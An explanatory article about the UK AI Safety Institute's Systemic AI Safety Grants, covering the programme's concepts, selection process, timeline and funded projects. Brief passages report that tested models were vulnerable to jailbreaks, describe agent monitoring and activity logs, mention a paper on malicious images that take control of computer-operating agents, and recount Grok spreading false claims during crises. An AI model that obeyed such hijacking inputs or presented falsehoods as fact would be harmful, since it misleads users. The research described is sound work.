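# The UK AI Safety Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants

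## What the programme is and what it means by systemic AI safety

The Systemic AI Safety Grants are a British government programme that funds research on the risks of using artificial intelligence (AI) across society, in places such as hospitals, courts, banks and power grids. The government announced the programme in May 2024, with up to £8.5 million in funding. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has led it. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

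AISI was founded in November 2023 and spent its first months mainly testing AI models. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). They had just published their first results, which covered what publicly available language models could do in cyber-attacks, in chemistry and biology, and when working autonomously, and how well the models' safeguards worked. On paper, AISI's remit was already wider. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists "societal impacts" among four areas for evaluation, with effects on democracy and on trust in institutions as examples. But the plan there was to evaluate AI systems for such effects, not to strengthen the institutions affected.

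### The Seoul announcement

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, explained the reasoning for the new programme in the progress report of 20 May 2024. He wrote that many of the risks come from deploying a model in a particular setting rather than from the model itself. So AISI had to ask whether society is resilient as well as whether models have dangerous capabilities.

Two days later Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the grants at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain co-hosted with South Korea. According to the UK government's press release, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, the grants were for studying how to protect society from risks such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks, while helping it to harness benefits such as higher productivity. Donelan called this the second phase of her plan. She said that tests for models were in place and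 that the next job was "making AI safe across the whole of society".

Shahar Avin, on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Christopher Summerfield, already a research director at AISI, were to lead the programme. The partners were UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. AISI also hoped to work with its counterparts abroad. Ten countries and the European Union had signed a statement of intent on such cooperation the day before, as Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* (2024) reported.

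The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), a guidance page published the same day, acknowledges that AISI's focus "to date" had been on the models themselves. The programme's name no longer included "fast" by the time applications opened nearly five months later.

### Systems rather than models

*Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute's answers to applicants' questions, defines systemic AI safety as the attempt to safeguard societies, and the key infrastructure within them, from present and future risks of deploying AI. Model safety, by contrast, means making the models less dangerous, for example by testing their harmful capabilities and adding technical safeguards. The definition of systemic AI safety is very broad, and the examples give a clearer idea of what it covers.

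The AI Safety Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) illustrates the programme's scope with AI-generated misinformation. The scope included projects that accept that AI output is often unreliable and look for ways to build people's trust in legitimate digital content, but excluded fine-tuning a model (training it further) so that its answers are more often true. Donelan's press release makes the same distinction for fake images. Researchers could propose ways to curb them on the platforms that spread them, but not in the models that generate them.

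An AI Security Institute post of 15 October 2024 uses cyber-attacks to draw a second contrast. A test of dangerous capabilities measures how far a model can help someone carry out an attack. A systemic study measures how vulnerable infrastructure such as a water company or hospital network is to such an attack, and looks for ways to make it less so, perhaps by using frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for defence. The two kinds of work inform each other, since defenders need to know what attackers' tools can do.

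### Where the idea comes from

AISI drew these ideas from earlier work, to which it referred applicants. The oldest strand of that work is system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt for decades with accidents in software-controlled machinery such as aircraft. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Its central claim is that safety is an emergent property of the whole arrangement of technology, people and institutions, so nobody can secure it through design choices on the model alone.

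One of Dobbe's cases is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged with their hands on the wheel, but American accident investigators found that the car's design had let the driver disengage for long stretches and rely too much on the automation. Another is predictive policing. Engineers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs look fair, but a police force with biased habits will still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods it already over-polices, and those arrests then become data for retraining the model. A model can therefore pass a fairness test and still contribute to harm, which is the main reason for wanting a programme like this one.

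*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the same idea to testing by proposing three layers of evaluation. For misinformation, the capability layer covers whether a system tends to produce false statements. The human-interaction layer covers whether people believe them, which depends on who is using the system and whether the application clearly labels synthetic content. The systemic layer covers effects on public knowledge and trust in shared media, which depend on factors such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions. The team gathered the safety evaluations that its members and reviewers knew of, up to October 2023. The search was not exhaustive, but most of the evaluations it found were in the capability layer and few were in the other two. AISI's published tests of May 2024 were also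 in the capability layer, and the grants were a way to support work in the other two.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), published in the month of the Seoul summit, is the closest match to the programme's thinking. It describes harm as a chain of steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes an initial harm, and a wider impact follows. Most AI safety work acts on the first two steps. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected damage from the later steps, taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. It compares this to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

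Their worked example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files.

- Avoidance makes the misuse harder or costlier, for instance by keeping staff contact details away from criminals.
- Defence accepts that the emails will arrive and trains staff to spot them.
- Remedy accepts that some will succeed, and limits the damage by planting false documents among the real ones.

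The argument for working on these later links is that the earlier ones are getting harder to control. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more people can build capable models, and some of them will leave the safeguards off. Safeguards also fail. Computer Weekly noted that all five models in AISI's first published tests were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The adaptation paper gives no evidence that any given measure works and explicitly makes no claims about the merits of its examples, which left much for a grants programme to find out.

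### The topics on offer

AISI asked applicants to think two to five years ahead. It expected more sectors of the economy to adopt AI, and models to get better at acting on a user's behalf and at generating audio and video. It thought models might become more personalised to a user's tastes and beliefs, and would interact with each other more often. It was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive.

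It then offered two lists of example topics, as starting points. Five cut across sectors: tools to monitor systemic risks, markets for AI risks, infrastructure for AI agents, governance tools, and the mapping of over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. The other ten went sector by sector:

- democracy and media
- education
- the economy and the labour market
- health, biosafety and biosecurity
- finance and insurance
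- law
- emergency services
- transport
- food, water and energy
- communications and other information technology

**Infrastructure for AI agents.** An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions with limited supervision, such as booking a holiday rather than only suggesting one. AISI wanted to know which threats from agents cannot be dealt with by testing before release, and how to put in place three measures from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An agent identifier shows a website or another agent that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens. Activity logs keep a record, which helps people investigate harms that appear late or only across many cases. Testing before release misses a lot because users change agents afterwards, by training them further or connecting them to outside tools. Some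 failures also arise only when many agents are in use. Agents built on the same model can share a weakness, and automated traders set off a feedback loop in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption, however, because the measures could harm privacy and concentrate power.

Some of the same researchers later widened the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They compare it with making roads safer by adding traffic lights and roundabouts, as distinct from training drivers. They also propose ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person and "rollbacks" that undo what an agent has done, among other additions. Adoption is the difficulty, because an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a rollback tool helps even when hardly anyone else has one. They suggest that people with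 few resources might concentrate on tools that do not need wide adoption, which is sensible advice for the holder of a small grant.

**Over-reliance and under-reliance.** Systemic over-reliance, in AISI's sense, occurs when many users or infrastructure companies rely on AI so heavily that they act on its wrong answers or have no plan for when it becomes unavailable. AISI mentions under-reliance only in passing; presumably it meant people turning down help that would have served them well. How much reliance is acceptable depends on how critical the task is and how easily something else could replace the model. AISI's example problem statement for applicants concerned chatbots that give legal and medical advice. It said that public bodies did not know how much people used these chatbots, and that they had no standard measure of appropriate reliance and no scenarios for how heavy use would affect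 the two professions. Existing benchmarks such as MedQA and LegalBench measure what a model can answer, but not how many people act on its answers.

**Insurance and other markets.** The hope is that prices can serve some of the purposes of regulation. If an insurer charges a hospital or a bank more for using AI carelessly, the customer has a reason to be careful. The insurer must be able to price the risk, so AISI asked how to do this for both continuing harms to particular communities and rare but enormous catastrophes. The catastrophes are harder to price because there is little or no record of past losses. Using insurance is also in some tension with AISI's own reading, because premiums are based on probabilities, and one of the seven lessons in Dobbe is that probabilities may be a poor way to understand and communicate safety.

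### How sharp the boundary is

The distinction between systems and models is clear for misinformation but much less clear elsewhere. Under agent infrastructure, AISI asks how "situational awareness and self-modification" affect the way agents interact. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes situational awareness as a language model's "ability to understand their own nature and context", and researchers measure it with benchmarks run on models. Answering AISI's question would therefore require a fair amount of model testing first. The distinction is also unclear in the finance topic, which invites better methods to assure AI tools, because in practice this means testing the tools.

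The sources also don't sharply separate systemic safety from model safety. Weidinger and colleagues say that the boundaries between their layers are gradual. Bernardi and colleagues include heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish among the defences against losing control to AI decision-makers, although this would ordinarily count as model safety. Dobbe's argument challenges the distinction more fundamentally, because if safety belongs to the whole arrangement, including the model, the best fix will sometimes be to change the model.

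The most workable reading is that AISI let researchers examine models as closely as they liked, provided that the changes they proposed were to something other than the models. On that reading, the boundary serves more to divide work between grantees and AISI's own model testers than to explain where risk comes from. AISI seems to have known that the concept was unsettled, since it counted "a shared understanding of Systemic AI Safety" among the main criteria for judging the first phase.

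### A new minister and a new reason

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Peter Kyle replaced Donelan. When the competition opened on 15 October, the government announced it under the headline *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Kyle said his focus was on "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country" to kickstart growth and improve public services, which required public trust that the grants would help to build. The main aim in May had been to protect society, with productivity as a further benefit, but by October the main aim was adoption, with safety as a means to it.

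This change in emphasis is easy to overstate. The Conservatives' founding paper for AISI had already argued that safer AI would lead to wider use, and deepfakes and cyber-attacks still came first in the October list of dangers. AISI's own post that day discussed public confidence and growth, but its definition of systemic AI safety still concerned the risks of deployment. Even so, the aims of safety and wider use can conflict. If a project found that emergency call centres should hold off from using AI for some years, that would be a plain success under Donelan's account but an awkward one under Kyle's. The list of partners had changed too. The October announcement named the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI, but did not mention the Alan Turing Institute or safety institutes abroad.

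## How the money was offered and the projects were chosen

The £8.5 million that Donelan announced was the maximum for the whole programme. When the competition opened in October 2024, the UK government put £4 million towards a first phase of about 20 projects and kept the remaining £4.5 million for later phases. Each first-phase project could get up to £200,000 over 12 months. The £4.5 million would have paid for another 22 grants of that size, but AISI planned to make the later awards larger, so there would presumably be fewer of them.

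The first awards were seed grants, small sums for exploratory or proof-of-concept work. Winners could also expect computing resources if needed and contact with specialists in AI and in particular sectors, according to *Seed grant*, a notice from C2D3, a data-science centre at Cambridge University.

### Who could apply

In May the UK government required only that applicants be based in the UK and "associated with" an organisation that could receive the money. By October the AI Safety Institute required the project lead to be an employee of the host organisation, which ruled out independent researchers unless an organisation hired them. The host could be a university, a business, a charity or a public body. A host not already eligible for UKRI funding had to be a non-academic organisation that could lawfully receive government subsidies and offer a research environment "of international standing".

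Each lead could submit one application and be a co-lead on one other, as long as the two together required no more than full-time work. Hosts could back as many applications as they liked.

Researchers abroad could join as co-leads, and up to 30% of a grant could go to international partners, which was £60,000 for a grant of the maximum size. UKRI would pay the British host, which had to check the partner itself and pass on the foreign share. A co-lead abroad could not take over if the British lead dropped out. UKRI's policy on international co-leads excludes Innovate UK, its arm for business innovation, so a company applying by that route apparently could not have a co-lead abroad.

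Firms and charities could take part without leading a project. Project partners normally contributed their own money or effort. Subcontractors did paid work for the host, and UKRI normally covered 80% of the full cost.

### What winners had to agree to

Grantees own the intellectual property that their projects generate, but they must make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public. They must also release any software under an open-source licence unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing. These terms fit the programme's aim of getting governments to adopt its tools quickly. They are less suitable for start-ups that want to sell their software, although the exception left some room to negotiate.

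The other conditions were strict for exploratory research. Projects had only 12 months, and AISI ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances under equality law, so a team that still had to hire a researcher had little time to spare. Grantees who overspent had to cover the difference from other funds. They had to report every quarter, attend regular meetings and workshops, and write a final report. They also had to tell their project officer immediately if spending differed from the annual plan by more than 5%, which is £10,000 on a full grant. AISI could suspend payments if reports were late or poor.

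### The sift

EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the review for AISI in two stages, the first of which cut the applications to a shortlist. Applicants needed only a rough budget at this stage, so applying took fairly little work.

The sift reviewers came from outside AISI and UKRI. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), an open call for reviewers, invited people from industry and the voluntary sector as well as academics. Reviewers were to read and score applications between 28 November and 5 December 2024, starting two days after the deadline. UKRI expected this to take each reviewer about three hours.

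That left little time for each application. More than 300 applications came in and more than 150 reviewers took part, according to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. If the reviewers kept to three hours each, they had about 450 hours in total, or an hour and a half per application. AISI's figures do not include the number of readers per application, but three readers could each have spent half an hour on it, and nine could each have spent ten minutes.

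More readers make scores more reliable. *A year in metascience (2025)*, from the UK government unit that studies how research funding works, the Metascience Unit, reports a trial of another review method. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean greater agreement, consistency rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Those figures come from a different competition, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong. But they suggest that a sift with only a few readers per application would have produced noisy scores, especially for applications close to the cut-off.

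### Was there a lottery?

When scores are too noisy to separate the middling applications, a funder can choose among them by lottery. AISI told applicants that it might do this, which it called partial randomisation. Usually, reviewers reject the weak applications and fund the best, and a lottery decides among the good ones near the funding cutoff. The Natural Environment Research Council, another part of UKRI, has had this option in one of its main schemes since 2023, for proposals that are highly competitive but below the very top tier.

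AISI's version of the draw would have come earlier in the process, to choose applications for the shortlist. This lowers the stakes, because the expert panel could still have rejected a weak application that got through by chance. However, a strong application that lost the draw would have had no second chance.

Supporters hope that a lottery will spare reviewers from deliberating over tiny differences and leave less room for bias. The evidence so far is limited. NERC (2025) found that its own scheme had a small effect that was often not statistically significant. After simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit concluded that the evidence was insufficient to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool.

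There is no published record of whether AISI used a lottery. When it announced the awards, AISI credited the shortlist to the external reviewers and did not mention a lottery. This makes it somewhat more likely that the shortlist was based only on scores, but a short news post could easily have left out a lottery.

### The panel and the odds

The sift produced a shortlist of 82 applicants, who had until 9 January 2025 to send in a detailed budget, information about their partners and whatever UKRI needed for its background checks. AISI had promised the sift results by mid-December, which gave applicants three or four weeks, including Christmas.

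An expert panel then assessed the 82 for merit and potential impact. Its chair was Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber-security company NCC Group and a member of EPSRC. AISI selected the final 20.

| Stage | Applications | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | over 300 | |
| Shortlisted | 82 | at most 27% |
| Funded | 20 | 24% |

At most about 7% of applicants won a grant. The two stages were about equally selective, but the sift removed over 218 applications and the second stage removed 62. Most rejections therefore came from reviewers who could spare a few hours, rather than from the panel or AISI.

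Money was also tight. Funding the whole shortlist at the maximum grant would have cost £16.4 million, nearly twice the entire programme's budget. AISI did not publish scores, so it is unclear from the figures how many of the 62 deserved funding.

### AISI's final say

AISI was to choose projects based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives". This gave it more control than a funder has when it follows a panel's ranking until the money runs out.

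A funder has good reasons to want that control. A panel that scores proposals one at a time can recommend five similar projects on chatbots in hospitals and none on power grids, so somebody has to look at the whole set. AISI was well placed to do this because it knew what its model testers were finding and what it wanted to learn before making larger grants. A project is also more likely to influence government if the officials who receive the results chose it.

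The main drawback is less independence, because AISI's minister wanted faster adoption of AI and some projects might argue against that. A research council is also a public body, but it has less of a stake in what a particular study of AI concludes. The final choices do not look especially cautious, as they include work on AI in judicial decisions and on training trade union members to deal with AI risks. The rejected applications would be a better test of this, but they are not public.

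AISI wanted the grants to reach groups of which it had "little awareness" or that it had "so far underestimated". Choosing projects by its own judgment also risked undermining that aim, because an institute may prefer people and ideas it already knows. The outside sift and the panel reduced this risk by making it hard for AISI to fill the shortlist with its acquaintances.

The process was less open than EPSRC's usual practice. EPSRC (2021) tells panel members that it will publish their names and organisations a month after they meet, whereas AISI's announcement names only the chair. According to *What happens after you submit your proposal*, EPSRC also aims to tell applicants in advance how it will assess them, even when it departs from its standard written peer review. AISI and its partners gave an outline in advance but left open whether they would use the lottery and reserved the right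 to change the process if demand required it. The announcement also omits the panel's ranking, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI chose the top 20 or passed over some of them.

The arrangement seems reasonable for a first round of small grants, where covering a range of topics matters more than funding the 20 highest-scoring proposals. It would have been easier to defend if AISI had published who was on the panel and how often AISI departed from its advice.

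### How fast were the "fast grants"?

In May 2024 the government said it would invite proposals "shortly", but applications did not open until 146 days later. The general election probably explains part of the wait. The prime minister called it on the day of the Seoul announcement, and the new Labour government had to supply the details, as Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* noted.

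Applicants had 42 days to apply, until 26 November. The AI Safety Institute's official listing, *Systemic Safety Grants*, scheduled the panel for early January, decisions for mid-January and the start of the grants for 5 February 2025. Detailed budgets were due on 9 January, which left about a week to check them, hold the panel and choose the winners.

The government had promised to confirm the winners at the end of January, but the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* dates the public announcement to 3 April, 57 days after the grants were due to begin.

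| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| First announcement to opening of applications | 146 |
| Opening to deadline | 42 |
| Deadline to planned start of grants | 71 |
| Deadline to announcement of winners | 128 |
| First announcement to announcement of winners | 316 |

Winners may have heard privately before April, but AISI wrote that the projects would deliver their insights "over the next 12 months", which suggests that the work was just beginning. At least one team started later. STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), from a doctoral training centre in London, reported in late April that Willis would join a funded project at King's College London in June.

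AISI gave no reason for the delay in its announcement. In February, between the planned decision and the announcement, it changed its name and sharpened its focus on security. On 5 March it opened a second scheme, the Challenge Fund. Either event could have distracted staff or led them to reconsider the list, but there is no direct evidence for this.

AISI's 128 days was still respectable by research-council standards. The Metascience Unit reported that a trial in which applicants reviewed one another took about three months off the assessment and decision process, making it 53–65% faster than typical UKRI calls. If "faster" means "in less time", a typical call takes roughly five months, compared with a little over four for AISI. The comparison is rough because the unit's figure may stop before the public announcement.

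AISI seems to have wanted to move faster. For the Challenge Fund, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* promised to name successful projects within 12 weeks. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a process in which applicants first send an expression of interest and, if shortlisted, work on the full application with a sponsor from AISI's research staff. This should save time and produce proposals closer to what AISI needs. But it also means AISI helps write the proposals it chooses between, so the worry about independence is greater than it was for the systemic grants.

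### What would count as success

AISI told applicants that it would judge Phase 1 mainly on whether it identified promising directions for the larger Phase 2 grants and led to a shared understanding of systemic AI safety, among the grantees and beyond. Its launch post, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, lists similar goals: to gain an initial understanding of the risks in key sectors, to build a wider research community and to find promising mitigations that later phases could promote.

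These are sensible aims for seed grants. A year's work on £200,000 is unlikely to make a hospital network measurably safer, but a funder can still learn from a failed project what not to fund next. The criteria also explain why the meetings and workshops were compulsory, because 20 teams working separately would have had little reason to develop a shared view of the subject.

They are hard to fail, however. AISI attached no numbers to them in its answers to applicants, and did not say who would decide whether an understanding had become "shared". Almost any 20 competent projects will produce a few promising directions. The link to Phase 2 is a harder test, since a direction for larger grants is useful only if somebody then makes those grants.

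## The twenty funded projects and what they have produced

Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects, going by the first organisation listed for each. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator) and one company, Newton's Tree. The 17 university awards went to 13 universities, with three going to Oxford and two each to Edinburgh and King's College London.

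Some businesses and foreign institutions take part without leading. Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics work with King's, and Emlyn Square works with HSE. Reihaneh Rabbany of McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, co-leads one of the Oxford projects. Southampton has a partner at Queensland University of Technology. The Turing Institute's award is a little unusual because the institute was originally a partner in the programme.

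AISI announced the awards in *Strengthening AI resilience*, which gives a title for each project and a line or so of description for each theme. The questions below paraphrase these titles and descriptions.

| Subject | First-named lead | Organisation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Adel Bibi | Oxford | How can one test and certify agents that operate a computer? |
| | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone | Edinburgh | How do agents behave in competitive and cooperative games? |
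| | Syed Zaidi | Leeds | What are the risks when agents make decisions in telecoms networks? |
| | Yali Du | King's College London | Do groups of generative agents cooperate? |
| Misinformation and disorder | Alexander Babuta | Alan Turing Institute | How does AI-enabled disinformation feed disorder after security incidents? |
| | Michael Bronstein | Oxford | How can AI agents judge whether information is reliable? |
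| Work and skills | Gina Neff | Queen Mary | How can workers spot and counter AI risks? |
| | Caitlin Bentley | King's College London | What skills do people need to work safely with AI-controlled machines? |
| | Brian Sheil | Cambridge | How can public bodies adopt AI safely and ethically? |
| High-stakes sectors | Haris Shuaib | Newton's Tree | How should clinics introduce and oversee language models? |
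| | John Keers | Ulster | How might courts use AI agents in judicial decisions? |
| | Alexander Serb | Edinburgh | How can AI guide investment strategies? |
| | Qian Lu | Coventry | What are the risks of developing self-driving vehicles with AI-generated data? |
| | Martin Thomson | HSE | How can hazardous industries use AI safely? |
| | Farhana Ferdousi Liza | East Anglia | What would make the use of AI more resilient and accountable? |
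| Privacy and secure computing | Marios Kogias | Imperial | How can AI models process confidential data securely? |
| | Shoaib Ehsan | Southampton | How can people stop AI from working out where a photo was taken? |
| | Mark McGill | Glasgow | What risks do smart wearables with built-in AI create? |
| Learning from incidents | Carl Macrae | Nottingham | How should people investigate AI incidents and learn from them? |
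| AI decision-making | Nick Hawes | Oxford | How can AI help with choices that have no clear best answer? |

### Gaps in the portfolio

The projects cover many of the topics that AISI had suggested to applicants, but no title mentions insurance or other markets for AI risk, emergency services, food, water and energy, biosecurity, or education. Titles don't show everything the projects cover. AISI lists education among the fields its grantees study, so a project with a general title presumably includes it, and HSE's work on hazardous sites may extend to energy. No title mentions over-reliance on AI either, though research on operators' skills or chatbots in clinics is likely to involve it. Four projects study agents, but none of their titles mentions agent identifiers or activity logs, two of the measures AISI had asked about.

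The most surprising gap is in defence against cyber-attacks. Research Connect's early notice of the competition, *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, gave three examples of suitable research: improving trust in authentic media, protecting energy or healthcare systems from AI-enabled cyber-attacks, and dealing with the side effects of AI systems that act autonomously online. There are projects on media and on autonomous systems, but no title mentions defending a power grid or a hospital against attackers, although ministers of both parties had cited cyber-attacks as a reason for the programme. The Imperial project is about securing the computing that runs AI models. The Leeds project deals with critical infrastructure, but the risk there comes from the agents working in the network. AISI may have received no strong proposals on the subject.

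### Rumours and deepfakes after a crisis

The Turing Institute's project examines how AI adds to misinformation of the kind that spread after three girls were murdered in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024. The murders set off days of rioting across the country. In *Riot Starter* (2026), Sam Stockwell, one of the project's leads, cites a parliamentary inquiry's conclusion that the lack of facts about the suspect "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow".

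Stockwell (2025) linked the project to the grant in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and promised a report in early 2026. The report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, came out in February 2026. Stockwell wrote it with Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reported that the three reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident involving AI. They found at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI had played a part.

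AI can do harm when people create, spread or read content. After the Southport attack, people used AI to make songs urging Britons to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake image of a survivor appearing to stage his injuries, which got more than 10 million views. Some of the content came from people apparently trying to help. When the FBI released blurry photos after the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, amateur detectives used AI to sharpen them. Many of the sharpened versions had false details, including changes to the suspect's face and shirt.

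The website Channel3Now was the first to publish a false name for the Southport suspect. Its creators had used a service that advertises AI-generated content to people seeking "passive income", according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. After a car drove into people at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. The people running these accounts seem to have wanted advertising or engagement revenue more than political influence.

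Chatbots can misinform people at the reading stage because their training data cannot include an event that is still unfolding, so they rely on whatever is online. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, presented old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian strike on a Pakistani airbase. It also named an innocent person as Kirk's killer, and dismissed a genuine police video of a London protest as fake, a false claim that reached two million views.

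These cases show that AI-generated falsehoods reach large audiences in a crisis, but they are weaker evidence that AI makes the violence worse. A list of 15 crises in which AI played a part cannot show how often AI does so, or what would have happened without it. The Channel3Now evidence suggests that AI repackaged the story, but a person could still have made up the name. Inauthentic accounts may not use AI. The best evidence of AI's added effect is an analysis that Stockwell cites, though it measured views rather than violence. During the riots, AI-generated xenophobic material with violent themes was three times as likely to get views as material made without AI.

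The team's advice is mostly about institutions, so the project closely fits AISI's definition of systemic safety. The team wants the government to have a crisis plan with set indicators and severity thresholds, so that officials know when to step in, and agreed ways to exchange data with AI companies. It also recommends that chatbots show a pop-up warning when users ask about an unfolding incident, and that Ofcom, the communications regulator, examine the advertising money behind fake news sites. Cutting off that money counts as avoidance and the pop-up warning as defence, in the terms of Bernardi and colleagues' paper on adaptation.

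None of this would do much about falsehoods from governments. During the Israel–Iran conflict of June 2025, Iran's supreme leader posted an AI-generated image of missile strikes, which got over six million views. Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-generated video that made the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran look precise, although the attack killed civilians.

Stockwell also sees uses for AI in responding to crises. In a trial with 2,000 people who believed at least one conspiracy theory, talking to a chatbot called DebunkBot reduced their confidence in the theory by 20%, and some of the reductions lasted up to two months. This is encouraging for old conspiracy theories, but the bot needs a lot of information about each one, which nobody has in the first hours of a crisis. A service on the Taiwanese messaging app LINE looks better suited to new rumours. It compares links that users send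 in with earlier fact-checks, and users can pass unmatched links to human checkers. The service handled more than 230,000 submissions during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Rating the credibility of websites

Bronstein, Rabbany and Shenyang Huang's project addresses misinformation by focusing on the websites it comes from. Checking claims one at a time is slow, and knowing which websites to trust could save people effort. But experts have rated relatively few sites. One of the largest collections of ratings covers 11,520 domains (main website addresses, such as bbc.co.uk).

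In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such ratings automatically. They credit the AISI grant and several other British and Canadian funders, and presented the work at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026.

They used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to build a network of domains connected by hyperlinks for each month, and they also collected the text of the pages. The dataset covers eight months, and the experiments use three of them, October to December 2024, around the American presidential election. After they removed domains with very few links, each of those three months still had at least 45 million domains and about a billion links.

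A language model converts a domain's text into a list of numbers that represents its content. A graph neural network, which learns about each point from the points around it, produces a second list from the hyperlinks. A small neural network then predicts the domain's rating from the two lists. In the most accurate version, the lists are averages over all three months.

In one test, the model predicted a credibility score between 0 and 1, based on ratings from six expert sources. In the other, it sorted 662,575 domains into reliable and unreliable. The results below are for December 2024 and use the best model of each type.

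| Method | Average error in score | Accuracy in sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every site | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, given only the domain name | 0.162 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 | 54.4% |
| Earlier method using link statistics | 0.145 | 56.0% |
| Hyperlinks only | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text only | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Text and hyperlinks | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Text and hyperlinks over three months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

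Text and hyperlinks clearly work better together than apart, while the extra months add little. The team highlights that its best error, 0.107, is about a third lower than the 0.162 of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The earlier method based on link statistics did better than GPT-5-mini, and the team's best error is about a quarter lower than that method's. GPT-5-mini also declined to rate 20% to 40% of the domains when it had no web search, and a larger or newer model might do better. The best method's largest error was about half the scale, so a tool that showed these scores to the public would sometimes be badly misleading.

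The 85% accuracy figure needs more caution, because it mostly measures how well the model detects phishing sites, which imitate other sites to steal people's details. About 650,000 of the labels came from phishing datasets and fewer than 5,000 from lists of misinformation sites. When Kondrup and colleagues trained a model on phishing labels alone, it scored 76.4% on the full test, almost the same as a model trained on every category. A model trained only on misinformation labels scored 47.1%, no better than chance. Detecting phishing and detecting misinformation are evidently different skills. The score test is a better measure of misinformation detection because it uses expert ratings of news sites.

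Another difficulty is that the web changes quickly. Only 19% of the links appeared in all three months. A model that used only links was 73% accurate in October, when it was trained, but 47.5% accurate in November. The accuracy of a model that also used text barely fell, from 81.4% to 81.2%.

The project has "trustworthy AI agents" in its title, but CrediBench is a resource an agent could use rather than an agent. *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel et al., 2025) describes a tool that suggests how an agent could use it. Rabbany helped to supervise the work, but Canadian funders paid for it, so it is not a product of the grant. A user types in a claim, and a language model searches the web for evidence and rates the claim from 0% to 100%. The tool advises sharing only claims that score above 60%. It also shows how credible its sources are, using the same collection of expert ratings as CrediBench.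 Predicted scores could extend those ratings to millions of sites that no expert has assessed, and the CrediBench team has released software for looking up the predictions.

### Agents, and projects close to model safety

Bibi's project at Oxford concerns agents that can send emails, make bank transactions or book travel for a user. Bibi explained in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* that the project aims to find weaknesses in these agents, develop ways of testing the agents, and work towards certifying and defending them. Much of this would ordinarily count as model safety. Certification has the best claim to be systemic, because a bank or hospital could use a certificate to decide which agents to let into its systems.

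*MIP against Agent* (2025), a paper on malicious images that can take control of computer-operating agents, probably belongs to this project. The acknowledgements credit "the UK AISI Fast Grant" with supporting Bibi, and "fast grants" was the programme's original name, but they don't name a project. The paper dates from March 2025, about a month after the grants were due to begin, so most of the research was probably done before the money could have made much difference.

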